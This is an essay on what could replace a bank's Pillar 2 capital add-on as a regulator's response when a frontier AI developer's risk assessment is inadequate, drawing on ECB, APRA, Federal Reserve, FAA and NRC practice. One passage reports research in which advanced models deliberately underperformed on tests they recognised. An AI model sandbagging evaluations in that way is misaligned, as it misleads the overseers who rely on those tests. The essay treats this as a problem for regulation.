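# What could replace a bank's extra capital requirement when a regulator finds an AI developer's risk assessment inadequate

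## What happens when a supervisor finds a bank's own risk assessment inadequate?

A bank must assess its own risks and show that it could absorb the losses they might cause. A public authority, called its supervisor, reviews the assessment. If the supervisor finds the assessment inadequate, it can order the bank to hold more capital, which is funding from the bank's owners that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors do. The order applies only to that bank, and the supervisor can set the amount to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

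Like banks, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models write assessments of their own risks. But they hold no capital against the harm their models might do, so a regulator who found an assessment inadequate would need to tighten something other than a capital requirement. The options include stronger safeguards, a delayed or narrower release, limits on computing power, and money set aside in a bond or a reserve. Whether any of these could replace a capital requirement depends on what the requirement does in banking, and in particular on how supervisors who doubt a bank's assessment decide how much extra capital it must hold.

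### Capital and the minimum for every bank

Banks lend mostly other people's money. Large euro-area banks get 64% of their funding from deposits, 17% from bonds and 7% from capital, according to *Reviewing the Pillar 2 requirement methodology* (Buch, 2025). Claudia Buch chairs the supervisory board of the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises those banks directly. When a borrower defaults, the loss comes out of capital first, so a bank with €7 of capital for every €100 of assets can lose €7 before any depositor or bondholder loses money.

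Regulators set the required capital as a share of the bank's risk-weighted assets, because a loan to a start-up is riskier than a government bond. They calculate risk-weighted assets by multiplying the value of each asset by a weight for its riskiness and adding up the results. If the weight is 20% for a safe mortgage and 100% for a loan to a company, a bank with €100 million of each has €120 million of risk-weighted assets. The weights come from a standard table or, if the supervisor agrees, from the bank's own statistical models.

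The basic minimum is 8% of risk-weighted assets. It dates from 1988, when the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, agreed its first common standard. According to *Prudential Capital Requirements for Banks*, a manual from the International Monetary Fund (Sonbul Iskender, Seal and Carvalho, 2026), the fixed weights of 1988 were too crude for the risks that banks were actually running. In 2004 the committee rebuilt the rules on three "pillars". Pillar 1 is the minimum for all banks, Pillar 2 is the supervisor's review of each individual bank, and Pillar 3 requires banks to publish information so that investors can judge them too.

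Some kinds of capital absorb losses better than others, and the minimum reflects that. At least 4.5 of the 8 percentage points must be common equity, mainly shares and retained profits, which the rules call Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1). Another 1.5 points may be instruments that convert to shares or lose their value when the bank gets into trouble. The last 2 points may be lower-grade capital that protects depositors only once the bank has failed.

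Pillar 1 covers three kinds of risk: borrowers defaulting, market prices moving, and operations going wrong through fraud, error or system failure. Buch mentions others that a table of asset weights doesn't capture well, including unexpected changes in interest rates, poor risk controls and weak business models. Pillar 2 exists to account for these differences between banks. Under Pillar 1 alone, two banks with identical loan books can have the same capital requirement even if only one has a competent risk department.

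### The bank's self-assessment, and the supervisor's review of it

Pillar 2 first requires a bank to have its own process for working out how much capital it needs given all its risks, including those that Pillar 1 misses, and a strategy for keeping that much. This process is usually called the Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process, or ICAAP. A bank doing this properly lists its risks, estimates how much it could lose on each, runs stress tests (for example, house prices falling by a third while unemployment doubles), and has its board oversee the work.

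Sonbul Iskender and her co-authors divide the supervisor's role into three parts. Supervisors must review the ICAAP and follow up on what they find. They should expect banks to operate above the Pillar 1 minimum, and must have the power to make them do so. They should also step in before a bank's capital falls below what its risks require. The Basel rules leave the method to each country, and methods differ a good deal. The United States uses stress test results to set a bank-specific buffer for its large banks, while Sweden publishes formulas for particular risks and handles the rest case by case. Deloitte's *Unpicking the ECB's new methodology for setting Pillar Two requirements* describes Britain's regulator as using its own methods to estimate the capital needed for each risk, with less direct use of general review scores. The ECB could have adopted that model but chose not to.

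The ECB's method is the best one to examine in detail because it applies one procedure to many banks and the ECB publishes much of it. Bobeică and Oprică report in *The role of judgement in supervisory scores and additional capital requirements* that the ECB directly supervised 114 banking groups at the end of 2024, which held almost 82% of the banking assets in the participating countries. The ECB reviews these groups every year in its Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process.

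Joint teams from the ECB and national authorities assess the bank. The ECB's *Supervisory methodology 2025* (2025) requires each team to score four elements: the bank's business model, its governance and risk management, the risks to its capital, and the risks to its liquidity (its ability to pay what it owes on time). Scores run from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk), and a 2 or 3 can carry a plus or minus. Within these elements, the teams also score individual risks such as credit risk.

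A score comes about in three phases:

1. The team collects data and works out which risks matter for this bank.
2. A formula turns a few standard indicators into a provisional "anchor" score. The indicators come from the reports that all banks file in the same format, not from the bank's internal figures, so that one bank's score means the same as another's.
3. The team looks at everything else it knows, including inspections, board papers and conversations with management, and may move the score away from the anchor within fixed limits. It has to write down why.

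The ECB calls the third phase "constrained judgement". Bobeică and Oprică note that supervisors may improve a score by at most one grade on the four-grade scale but may worsen it by up to two.

For most risks, the team separately scores the level of risk in the bank's portfolio and how well the bank controls that risk. A control score of 2, "adequate", leaves the level score unchanged. Strong control allows the team to improve the combined score, and weak control allows it to make the score worse. A bank with a fairly safe portfolio can therefore get a middling score because nobody seems to be monitoring the portfolio.

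Supervisors examine the ICAAP separately. They check how the bank identifies, measures and adds up its risks, whether management uses the results in daily decisions, and whether the bank plans ahead for its capital needs. If they don't find the bank's capital plan credible, they challenge and adjust it.

### From scores to an add-on

Until the requirements for 2026, the ECB set capital add-ons from the top down. Supervisors derived a total add-on from the bank's overall score, then used figures from the bank's own ICAAP to split that total among the different risks. They checked each part against similar banks and their own judgement, then added the parts up again.

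For 2027 requirements, supervisors reverse the order. Under the new method, according to KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that advises banks on the process, supervisors first set a separate add-on for each risk, choosing a figure within a range determined by that risk's score. For a score of 2, the range is 10 to 25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). They then add the figures together and adjust the total, again using constrained judgement.

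Buch is explicit that supervisors no longer use the bank's ICAAP figures to calculate the add-on, but that the *quality* of the ICAAP still counts because it feeds into the scores for the business model, internal governance and risk management. A poor self-assessment is evidence that the bank does not understand its risks. This evidence worsens a score, and the worse score leads to a higher add-on. Under the new method, if the bank says it needs €9 billion and the supervisor says €10 billion, the add-on is not the difference between the two figures.

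As an example of the calculation, a hypothetical bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, so one basis point is €10 million and its Pillar 1 minimum is €8 billion. Its supervisors find that the stress test in its ICAAP includes no fall in property prices greater than 5%, although a large part of the loan book depends on property. They conclude that the bank's risk managers either did not notice or did not feel free to object, and they change the governance score from 2 to 3. Credit risk already scored 3, and the other risks score 2.

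| Risk | Score | Range (basis points) | Chosen | In euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business model | 2 | 10–25 | 20 | €200 million |
| Governance and risk management | 3 | 30–70 (invented) | 60 | €600 million |
| Credit | 3 | 30–70 (invented) | 50 | €500 million |
| Market | 2 | 10–25 | 10 | €100 million |
| Operational | 2 | 10–25 | 15 | €150 million |
| Interest rates | 2 | 10–25 | 15 | €150 million |
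| Sum | | | 170 | €1.7 billion |

Only the range for a score of 2 comes from KPMG. The range for a score of 3, the scores and the list of risks are made up for the example. Suppose the supervisors then look at the total and add another 10 basis points because they decide the property problem makes the credit and governance weaknesses worse together than separately. That brings the add-on to 180 basis points, or €1.8 billion, so the bank must now have €9.8 billion of capital instead of the €8 billion minimum. European law requires at least 56.25% of the add-on, a little over €1 billion, to be CET1, the highest-quality capital.

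The bank's board can see directly what the decision costs. With a governance score of 2 and a charge of, say, 20 basis points, the bank would have needed €400 million less capital. If it fixes its stress tests and the supervisors accept the changes, the score can return to 2 and the charge can fall with it. Sonbul Iskender and colleagues describe such add-ons as a temporary safeguard that a supervisor can withdraw once the bank's improvements have proved effective.

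We can only infer how much the real ranges rise with the score. The average add-on across ECB-supervised banks is about 210 basis points, but eight separate risks, all with a score of 2 and at the top of their ranges, would add up to only 200. So either scores of 3 add much more than scores of 2, or the final adjustment adds more than its place as the last step suggests. The first seems more likely, because the average overall score is about 2.5.

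Before a decision becomes binding, the supervisors explain their draft to the bank's management, and the bank has a right to respond. The final decision must give reasons, and it can also impose measures other than capital requirements, such as limits on a line of business. Requirements lag behind the data used to set them. The 2025 review relied mainly on figures from the end of 2024 and set requirements for 2026. The ECB first applied the new method in its 2026 review, for requirements that take effect on 1 January 2027.

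According to Buch, supervisors changed the procedure because it was complicated and they wanted a more direct way to act on weaknesses that banks leave uncorrected for years, notably in governance and internal controls. KPMG and Deloitte both say the change makes requirements clearer only if supervisors disclose the separate figures along with the total, since a bank otherwise can't tell how much each fault adds to its requirement. Deloitte adds that banks may find it harder to forecast their own requirements now that the link to the ICAAP is weaker.

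### How large real add-ons are, and how rarely they move

In its 2025 review, the ECB (2025) put the average add-on for 2026 at about 2.1% of risk-weighted assets, and all requirements and guidance together at 15.6%. Subtracting the 8% minimum and the add-on leaves about 5.5 points, made up of general buffers and "guidance". Banks must hold the buffers on top of the minimum so that they have capital to draw on in bad times. The guidance is a further amount that the ECB expects a bank to hold in case of a severe downturn. It is based mainly on stress tests, and a bank that falls short of it faces closer scrutiny but no automatic penalty.

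The Banque de France's *ECB keeps capital requirements broadly stable for 2026 amid persisting global challenges* (2025) puts the same add-on at 1.2% because it counts only the part that banks must meet with CET1. This is consistent with the 2.1% figure, since that part is 56.25% of the add-on, or just under 1.2%.

Supervisors do impose small charges. For 2026, six banks had an extra charge for leveraged finance (loans to companies that already carry heavy debt), averaging 16 basis points. For the invented bank, that would be €160 million, compared with a total requirement of nearly €10 billion.

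Supervisors seldom make large changes to a bank's capital add-on. By KPMG's figures, 52 banks, about half of those under ECB supervision, had exactly the same add-on in 2026 as in 2025. The average yearly change since 2020 has been less than 5 basis points. Increases and decreases may partly cancel in that average, but KPMG also counts only 12 cases since 2020 in which a bank's add-on moved by 50 basis points or more in a year, and only three in which it moved by 75 or more. With some 110 banks and six yearly rounds, those 12 cases are fewer than one decision in fifty.

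The new method was not meant to change that. Buch expected no abrupt movements from it, since supervisors would still assess each bank's risks in the same way. On 19 November 2026 the ECB (2026) announced the results of the first full round, and the headline was that capital requirements would remain "broadly stable" for 2027.

The add-on may be stable because the banks themselves changed little. Three quarters of them received the same overall score in 2025 as in 2024, and an add-on that follows the score should then stay the same too. Or supervisors may be reluctant to change the add-on once they have set it. KPMG's account offers some support for this second explanation, at least for improvements. It suggests that supervisors find it hard to justify a better score without strong quantitative evidence, and that a poor impression of a bank's management is more likely to hurt the bank than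 a good impression is to help it. This account comes from a firm whose clients are the banks, though the lopsided limits on judgement also support it. Either way, the add-on is mostly fixed in practice. Supervisors usually adjust it by small amounts, and a rise of half a percentage point in one year is unusual.

### The matching documents at AI developers

AI developers have no ICAAP, but they produce three kinds of document that do some of its work.

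A safety framework is a company's standing policy on severe risks. It lists the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help with making a biological weapon or attacking computer networks, and the protections the company will have in place before it trains or releases a model with those capabilities. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework later that year, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Their thresholds and vocabulary differ.

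A risk report applies such a policy to actual models at a given date. It describes what the developer's tests found, which safeguards are running (filters against misuse, monitoring of the model's behaviour, security for the files that contain the trained model), and how much risk the developer thinks remains. It is the closest of the three documents to an ICAAP because it covers the developer's actual exposure and concludes whether the safeguards are enough.

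A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from industries like nuclear power and offshore oil, where operators have to make such arguments. An AI developer might start with the claim that releasing a certain model will not noticeably help amateurs make a biological weapon, then break that claim into parts that evidence can support or undermine. The developer could argue that the model lacks the knowledge, using tests on difficult laboratory questions as evidence, or that it has the knowledge but the filters stop nearly everyone who tries to get it out. A reviewer can challenge any of these parts, for example by arguing that the tests were too easy or that the people trying to get past the filters gave up after a week.

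In that respect, a safety case is easier to criticise than many ICAAPs. But a bank's ICAAP concludes with an amount of money, in the same currency and measured against the same base as every other bank's, and the supervisor responds in the same unit. A developer's risk report usually concludes in words, for example that the remaining risk is low.

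## What does extra capital do for a bank, and why does an AI developer have no equivalent?

In July 2019 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) ordered three of the country's biggest banks, ANZ, National Australia Bank and Westpac, to hold A$500 million more capital each. All three were financially sound. But an inquiry had recently found that Commonwealth Bank, a fourth big bank, managed its non-financial risks badly, and APRA had then asked the boards of 36 financial companies to assess whether they had the same weaknesses. Many did, according to APRA (2019), and the three banks had to hold the extra capital until they fixed the weaknesses identified in their self-assessments.

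Money seems an odd answer to a weak risk culture. It makes more sense once the separate effects of an add-on are clear.

### What one add-on does

Most obviously, extra capital lets a bank absorb larger losses. According to the think tank Brookings (2016), the ideal kind of capital for this never has to be repaid and carries no compulsory dividend or interest. A bank in trouble can stop paying dividends to shareholders but must still pay its depositors. The bank lends its capital out like the rest of its funding, rather than keeping it as cash in a vault.

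Extra capital also makes failure less likely, since a bank fails when losses use up its capital or when depositors fear that losses will. *Bank Capital and Financial Stability*, a review of the research, reports that banks with higher capital ratios were more likely to survive crises, but adds that the evidence is not conclusive. Part of the difference may come from better management, which could lead a bank both to hold more capital and to survive.

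A third effect works on the owners. Shareholders keep all the gains from a successful gamble, but if it fails badly they lose only what they put in, and the bank's creditors bear the rest. *Bank Capital*, an article on banking rules, therefore treats capital as a discipline on risk-taking as well as a cushion. More capital also spreads the profit more thinly. If the invented bank with the €1.8 billion add-on earns €1 billion a year, its return on capital is 12.5% at the €8 billion minimum and about 10% at €9.8 billion. (The true cost is smaller, because the bank needs less debt and its shares become safer.)

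Finally, the owners have a reason to fix the fault, because the supervisor will then lift the capital add-on. This incentive is probably weaker than it looks. If shareholders expect 10% a year and debt would have cost 4%, an add-on of A$500 million costs a bank about A$30 million a year, which is a small amount for a bank that earns billions in annual profit. NAB took more than four years to get its add-on lifted, and Westpac took more than six. APRA (2026) found that Bendigo and Adelaide Bank, a smaller lender with a A$50 million add-on, still had serious weaknesses after trying for several years to fix them. APRA kept the add-on and also imposed conditions on the bank's licence.

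### Why one number can cover very different risks

A bank's equity is everything it owns minus everything it owes. Money and Banking's *A Primer on Bank Capital* (2014) points out that equity can absorb losses nobody foresaw. A wave of mortgage defaults and a fine for mis-selling insurance are very different events, but each reduces equity by its cost in euros.

This lets supervisors estimate risks separately and add up the results. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, or PRA, sets extra capital for credit, market and operational risks, for pension obligations, and for trouble elsewhere in a bank's corporate group. The European Union's banking authority, the EBA (2026), tells supervisors not to reduce the total on the grounds that different kinds of risk rarely cause losses at the same time.

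Some of these estimates are much better than others. For market risk, the PRA aims for enough capital to cover a loss expected only once in 1,000 years. It admits that operational risk is hard to size because the worst losses are rare, very large and poorly documented. But the supervisor does not have to predict which risk will materialise, because capital that a bank holds for its poor governance can also cover losses on bad mortgages.

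Capital can't supply cash at short notice. In 2026 ING's Australian bank told APRA that it had been miscalculating its liquidity for years. It had reported about 160% of the liquid assets it would need in a crisis, when the true figure had at times been below the required 100%. APRA (2026) added A$50 million to the bank's capital requirement because of the weak controls, but raised its liquidity requirement to address the liquidity problem.

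### Five tests for a replacement

A regulator that finds an AI developer's self-assessment inadequate has found a shortfall, a gap between the safety the developer claims and the safety the regulator thinks the developer has shown. A lever is anything the regulator could impose or tighten in response. The effects of bank capital suggest five tests for a lever.

A lever is *graduated* if the regulator can set it at many levels between nothing and the maximum. Owners then pay more for a larger shortfall, and the regulator can grant partial relief for a partial repair. APRA imposed Westpac's charge in two steps of A$500 million in 2019 and removed it in two steps in 2024 and 2025 (APRA, 2025).

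It is *measurable* if the regulator can state the requirement as a quantity, in the same unit for every firm, and someone outside the firm can check whether the firm meets it. ANZ's *APRA to apply additional operational risk capital requirement* (2019) put the A$500 million at 18 basis points of the bank's CET1 ratio. When APRA removed Westpac's last A$500 million, Westpac's ratio rose by about 17 basis points, according to Reuters' *Australian regulator removes $324 million capital add-on on Westpac* (2025). This test applies to the lever, not to the shortfall. APRA had no measure of risk culture, and it gave three banks the same round number, which suggests judgement more than calculation. But it could still check exactly whether each bank met the requirement.

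A lever is *general* if the regulator can use it against shortfalls of different kinds. APRA used the same kind of add-on for NAB's risk culture and for ING's faulty liquidity reports, and the ECB uses one for loans to heavily indebted companies.

A measure is *protective* if it prevents or covers some of the harm even when the firm never fixes the fault. Bendigo's A$50 million in extra capital is protective because it can absorb losses while the weaknesses persist.

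It is *reversible* if the regulator can lift it once the firm has fixed the fault, leaving the firm as free as it was before. APRA imposed a A$1 billion add-on on Commonwealth Bank in 2018, halved it in 2020 as the bank made progress, and removed the rest after checking that the repairs would last (APRA, 2022). It later removed NAB's add-on on the same grounds, with immediate effect (APRA, 2024).

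A replacement can work like the bank mechanism only if it passes the first two tests, which require it to be graduated and measurable. If the regulator's only response is all-or-nothing, it must either ignore a small shortfall or overreact to it. If nobody can check compliance, the regulator is back to taking the developer's word. The other three tests determine whether copying the mechanism is worthwhile, since a tax on developers could be graduated and measurable without protecting anyone.

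### Why a developer's own equity doesn't do this work

AI developers have capital in the banking sense. Their shareholders have invested billions of dollars, and that money takes the first losses if the business does poorly. A regulator could order a developer to raise another $1 billion. The order would be graduated, measurable and reversible, but it would offer little protection and might even add to the danger. Banks must hold capital in proportion to their risk-weighted assets, so a bank that can't raise more must lend less. A developer would face no comparable limit and could spend the new $1 billion on training a more capable model.

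Even if the regulator could stop that, the developer's equity would not work like a bank's, mainly because most of the losses fall on outsiders. When a borrower defaults, the bank loses the money. If criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear the loss, and the developer shares it only if it has to pay damages. A failing bank harms outsiders too, but capital reduces that harm by keeping the bank solvent. Keeping an AI developer solvent doesn't stop people from misusing its models. Courts could shift more of the loss onto the developer, but only up to what it can pay.

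Money also can't repair some of the losses AI could cause. A depositor who gets €1,000 back from a failed bank has lost only time, but no payment can bring back someone who dies in an epidemic started with an engineered virus. Compensation works for the many AI harms that are financial, such as fraud. It works worst for biological weapons and the other severe risks that developers' safety frameworks cover.

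AI developers are also harder to audit than banks. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes rules modelled on Basel for the AI systems that developers use internally, and lists several ways the comparison with banks fails. One is that capability is not a balance-sheet quantity. A bank's assets must equal its liabilities plus its capital, and an auditor can ask a borrower whether a loan exists. No such equation links a model's dangerous abilities to anything an auditor can count. A test may find nothing because the ability is absent, the test was too easy, or the model held back. Mehta cites research in which advanced models deliberately did badly on tests they recognised.

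Bank figures are less reliable than this contrast suggests. ING's liquidity ratio was wrong for years. Mehta notes that banks reduce their risk-weighted assets by choosing favourable assumptions for their own models, and regulators have responded by barring a bank's total from falling below 72.5% of what the standard table gives. But someone could work out ING's correct ratio from the bank's positions, while there may be no comparable records for working out a model's hidden abilities.

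Mehta also finds that AI developers have no counterparties who continuously reprice their risk. When bondholders begin to doubt a bank, they charge it more, which warns the supervisor and puts pressure on the bank between annual reviews. Insured depositors have less reason to pay attention. Investors value AI developers too, but mostly for their future profits. Because outsiders bear most of the harm, a developer's value can rise even as its models become more dangerous.

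The last difference is that AI has no lender of last resort. If a sound bank runs short of cash, the central bank can lend to it and stop a run. Mehta sees no equivalent once a misaligned system (one pursuing aims its developers did not intend) has begun to spread. A lever for AI therefore has to take effect before the harm occurs, and quickly. Mehta estimates that AI capabilities advance in cycles of weeks to quarters, while credit cycles last years. The ECB bases its requirements on figures about a year old. An AI regulator with a similar lag could be judging models that the developer had already replaced.

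### Is it enough to copy the function?

Mehta anticipates the objection that ratios and buffers would look rigorous but give false assurance without the conditions that make them work in banking. He replies that the proposal copies the function of the bank rules, not their form. Its measures of AI risk would begin as estimates, which trials would then correct or discredit.

The reply holds for most of what a capital add-on does, because other measures can have similar effects without relying on a balance sheet. A delayed release costs the owners money, and they can end the delay by fixing the fault. Better safeguards can make a disaster less likely, much as capital makes a bank failure less likely.

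Capital's ability to absorb losses is harder to carry over to AI developers. A bank can use the same capital to cover any loss, including one nobody foresaw, so extra capital is useful even if the supervisor is wrong about which risk the shortfall concerns. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, by contrast, does nothing if somebody steals the model. An AI regulator who wants to copy this function will therefore probably need several measures instead of one, and will have to know which risk the shortfall concerns.

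Measurement doesn't transfer easily either. Outsiders can check a bank's add-on because it is a sum of money in a set of accounts. Mehta would calibrate the AI version through exercises in which one team simulates, say, the theft of a developer's internal AI agent and another team responds. The organisers would record how long the response took and whether developers adopted the fixes. Such exercises could reveal a slow response, but it is hard to see how they could establish that a given score corresponds to a given chance of disaster. The objection therefore seems right about the size of the buffer.

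But it also applies to much of bank supervision. Nobody has watched banks for long enough to confirm an estimate of a once-in-1,000-years loss, and APRA could not have proved that a weak risk culture called for A$500 million instead of A$400 million. Supervisors can accept rough judgements about size because they can check compliance exactly, and because extra capital gives some protection at whatever level they choose. A regulator's rough judgement about an AI developer would be good enough if the tool it used had the same two properties.

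## What do regulators impose when more capital is not the remedy?

Bank supervisors do not rely on capital alone. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory review process* (2019), the international standard behind Pillar 2, warns supervisors against treating capital as "a substitute for addressing fundamentally inadequate control or risk management processes". Supervisors must also consider remedies such as internal limits, better controls and larger provisions (money set aside for loan losses).

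If a bank can't tell which of its borrowers are in trouble, an extra €500 million of capital lets it lose more before it fails but doesn't help it identify them. Better systems take time to build, and the bank keeps lending in the meantime, so the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Four key principles* (2019) treats extra capital as an interim measure until the problems are fixed. An AI regulator could also order a developer to fix its risk assessment, but it would need a different interim measure.

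### Twelve powers, half of them not about money

European law gives supervisors many alternatives. Article 104 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, in *Title VII Prudential Supervision*, sets out the minimum powers every bank supervisor must have. At the end of 2020, it listed twelve.

Six of them work through the bank's finances. The supervisor can demand more capital, stricter provisions or more liquidity, make the bank retain its profits, stop payments to shareholders, and limit bonuses to a share of net revenue. The other six would make sense for almost any kind of firm. The supervisor can:

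- order the bank to strengthen its risk management and its process for assessing its own capital needs
- demand a plan for getting back into compliance, with a deadline
- restrict the bank's business, or ask it to sell activities that are too risky
- make it reduce the risk in its activities, products and systems, including those it outsources
- require more frequent reports to the supervisor
- require it to publish more.

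Sam Woods, head of Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, mentions in *Clinical supervision* (2026) that supervisors can also remove a bank's managers and board members, fine the bank or revoke its licence.

A supervisor can apply several of these powers more or less strictly. It can require reports quarterly or daily, and restrict one product or a whole business line. But these measures have no common unit, so a supervisor can't add them up across different faults as it can with basis points of capital. There is no way to say, for example, how many extra reports equal a ban on one type of loan.

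### Orders to repair

The ECB's most common response to a fault is to tell the bank to fix it. It gave such instructions, which it calls qualitative measures, to 100 of the 105 banks assessed in its annual review (*Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP*, 2025). About 40% of the measures concerned credit risk, 17% governance and 11% capital adequacy. The ECB told some banks to correct weak stress tests in their ICAAPs, the same fault as at the invented bank with the €1.8 billion add-on.

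Banks with more problems receive more measures, up to a point. Banks with an overall score of 3-minus, close to the bottom of the scale, received six new measures on average. Banks with worse scores received fewer, because the ECB wanted them to finish the work it had already ordered.

Every bank's general add-on reflects its scores, but the ECB rarely imposes a separate capital charge for a specific fault. For 2026, 14 banks had a charge for borrowing too much, six had one for leveraged finance, and nine had one for setting aside too little against bad loans. The bad-loan charge had applied to 18 banks a year earlier, and the number fell partly because some of them had corrected the fault. Buch (2025), in *Introductory statement*, described the capital requirements as complementing the qualitative measures.

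The ECB's capital charge for setting aside too little against old bad loans is unusual because the fault is itself an amount of missing money, so supervisors can size the charge to it. Suppose the ECB expects a bank to have set aside €300 million against these loans, and the bank has set aside only €220 million. For a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, the €80 million gap is 8 basis points, which is also the average gap the ECB reported for 2025. The actual charges ranged from 3 to 18 basis points. Poor governance has no such amount attached, so the ECB has to use scores and ranges.

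One weakness of repair orders is that they pile up. *Timely remediation for more resilient banks* (Narring, Catarineu Rabell and colleagues, 2026) reports around 12,000 open measures at the end of 2025, or about 100 per bank, ranging from trivial to very serious. The ECB closed 1,200 more measures than it created that year. It now lets banks close minor ones without sending in documents, and it planned to start reviewing all open measures in October 2026 to drop those that no longer matter. A bank with 100 open measures has to choose which to work on, and may not choose the ones its supervisor would.

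### Charging for delay

An ECB supervisor said in *European Central Bank (ECB) interview*, published by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, that "capital requirements alone are not sufficient" for banks with serious weaknesses. The rating agency Scope had already reported a tougher approach. Lambert (2024), in *Supervisory changes to assess bank risk and calculate capital add-ons*, expected more legally binding orders and more penalties for banks that failed to carry them out.

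Supervisors escalate in steps. In an interview about banks' poor risk data, the ECB said it starts with a conversation, then sends a letter without legal force, then a binding one. A stronger measure is the periodic penalty payment, which accrues daily from a missed deadline until the bank complies, for at most six months, according to Mondaq's *ECB climate related enforcement*.

In November 2025, the ECB disclosed its first such penalty over climate risk, against a bank that had failed to complete, within four months, an assessment of which climate risks were material to it. The second penalty was €7.55 million, against Crédit Agricole. The bank had missed a 31 May 2024 deadline for the same kind of assessment, according to *ECB imposes periodic penalty payments on Crédit Agricole*, a summary on the regulation-tracking site reg-monitoring.pages.dev.

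These two cases are close to the AI problem because the ECB penalised unfinished self-assessments. An AI regulator with the legal power could copy the method without much change. The penalty is a sum in euros that grows with each day of delay, it can enforce any order with a deadline, and it stops when the firm complies. But it protects nobody while it accrues. The amount also depends on how late the bank is, so a bank that overlooks a huge risk for ten days could pay less than one that overlooks a small risk for a hundred. €7.55 million is also a small sum for a bank that earns billions of euros a year.

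The method also needs an order specific enough for the supervisor to identify the day the bank complied. An order to complete an assessment is reasonably specific in this sense, but an order to improve risk culture is not. For faults such as a poor risk culture, some regulators have limited what the firm can do until they are satisfied.

### Wells Fargo's frozen balance sheet

On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion, until it had improved its governance and controls. The Federal Reserve was responding to abuses at the bank. In one of them, employees under pressure from sales targets had opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised.

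To get the cap lifted, the bank had to submit plans to improve board oversight and risk management, win the Federal Reserve's approval, carry out the plans, and pass an independent review. The original order set the end of September 2018 as the date for that review. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it.

A cap on assets is as measurable as a capital requirement, since both are calculated from the same financial statements. The Federal Reserve compared the limit with the bank's average assets over two quarters, so that a brief rise in assets would not breach it. It could in principle have chosen any figure, and it used the bank's total assets at the last year-end, $1.95 trillion. That figure can't be derived from the unauthorised accounts, and the cap would presumably have been the same if there had been half as many of them.

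The cap hurt Wells Fargo far more than a typical add-on would have. The bank's shares fell more than 9% on the next trading day, though the whole market fell about 4%. While the cap was in force, the assets of its rival JPMorgan Chase grew from about $2.5 trillion to about $4.4 trillion. The cap may have kept the repairs going after public anger faded, but they still took years, and in 2021 another regulator fined Wells Fargo $250 million over faults that included slow progress.

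The cap also stopped lending that the government wanted, because a limit on total size restricts useful growth as well as harmful growth. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, the Federal Reserve had to exempt emergency loans to small businesses, and it required the bank to give up the profits from them.

### Boeing's monthly production limit

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and had not put back the four bolts that held it in place.

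The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first grounded 171 aircraft of the same type pending inspection. On 24 January it announced that it would not approve any increase in 737 MAX production until it was satisfied with Boeing's quality control, which held Boeing to 38 aircraft a month. In an audit over the following weeks, Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks.

The limit was again the level the firm already had permission for. It did not restrict output for about the first year, because Boeing slowed its own production line and then lost seven weeks to a strike. Boeing reached the limit of 38 a month only in the spring of 2025. Until then, the FAA's refusal to allow more mainly affected Boeing's plans, which had included about 50 a month.

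The FAA was more precise about what it would consider before raising Boeing's production limit. It and Boeing agreed on six indicators of the factory's health, including hours of rework per aircraft, shortages of parts, and the number of unfinished jobs that moved down the line with the aircraft. These can be counted, and they describe the fault much better than a production rate does, but the FAA had no formula for converting them into a permitted rate. Its inspectors reviewed the production lines and made a judgement, and in October 2025 the agency allowed 42 aircraft a month. Boeing planned to ask for further increases in steps of about five, at least six months apart.

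The FAA imposed a fixed limit but relaxed it in small steps. This is useful when a regulator can't measure a fault well. Raising the monthly limit by four aircraft lets the FAA test whether the repairs hold at a slightly faster pace, and refuse the next increase if they don't.

### The nuclear regulator's scale

Since 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has graded each significant inspection finding at a power plant by severity, using a colour scale. For most equipment faults, the colour depends on how much the fault raised the chance of damage to the reactor's core, which analysts estimate with a model of how failures at the plant could combine.

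Suppose a valve was broken for three months, and running with it broken for a full year would raise the plant's chance of core damage by 8 in 100,000. The finding counts as a quarter of that, or 2 in 100,000, which is rated yellow. The colours then determine the plant's column in a table called the Action Matrix.

| Colour of finding | Added yearly chance of core damage | Column after one such finding | NRC's response |
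|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | Routine inspection |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 2 | Checks on the operator's account of the cause |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 3 | A broader inspection, including related weaknesses |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | 4 | A large team inspection, including safety culture |

Findings accumulate, so two yellows also put a plant in column 4. In column 5 the plant may not operate.

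Arkansas Nuclear One, a plant with two reactors, is an example. In March 2013 contractors dropped a generator part weighing more than 500 tons. The accident killed one worker and cut off one reactor's outside power supply. The NRC gave that reactor a preliminary rating of red, but settled on yellow after hearing the operator's analysis. Inspectors later found gaps in the plant's flood barriers, which the NRC also rated yellow, and in March 2015 it moved both reactors to column 4. It moved them out in June 2018, after confirming the operator's repairs.

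Of the three cases, this is the only one in which the regulator scaled its response to the fault, and it did so coarsely. Each colour covers a tenfold range of risk, and the operator has good reason to dispute findings near a boundary. For faults that the plant models don't cover, such as poor emergency planning, the NRC relies on written criteria and judgement.

The response is also fairly mild. Before column 5, the regulator mostly increases inspection. The operator pays for it by the hour and has to do a great deal of work to satisfy the inspectors, but the plant can keep running at full power. More inspection makes it more likely that someone finds the next fault, but it doesn't limit the damage if the fault is missed.

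### Acting without capital to fall back on

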